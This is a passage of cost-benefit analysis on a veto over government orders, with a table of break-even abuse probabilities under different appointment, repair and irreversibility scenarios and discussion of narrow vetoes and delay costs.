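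| Situation | Harm the veto prevents per attempt | Cost of the veto | Chance of abuse at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent veto holders | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| The leader appoints all three, and they decide alike | 42 | 4 | 9.5% |
| The leader appoints all three for loyalty | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| A court later repairs three quarters of the harm | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Nobody can undo the harm | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
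| The veto covers only the riskiest tenth of orders | 60 | 0.4 | 0.7% |

The last row covers a hypothetical case in which a tenth of the orders, such as those that single out regions or change who can give instructions, carry most of the danger. A veto over these alone might cost a tenth as much as a veto over all orders and still stop 60 percent of abuses. The narrower veto would then be worthwhile at a much lower chance of abuse. But officials could try to word harmful orders so that the veto didn't cover them.

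Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of abuse in a given term is 2 percent or 10 percent, so the calculation is more useful for comparing government functions. If the chance is 2 percent, the veto would do more harm than it prevented if it covered everything the benefits agency does, but it would be worth having for systems that could help rig an election.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a veto held up a military system during an attack, the expected harm from the delay might be 40 units instead of 4. The break-even chance would then return to 5 percent, even for an abuse that does 1,000 units of permanent harm.
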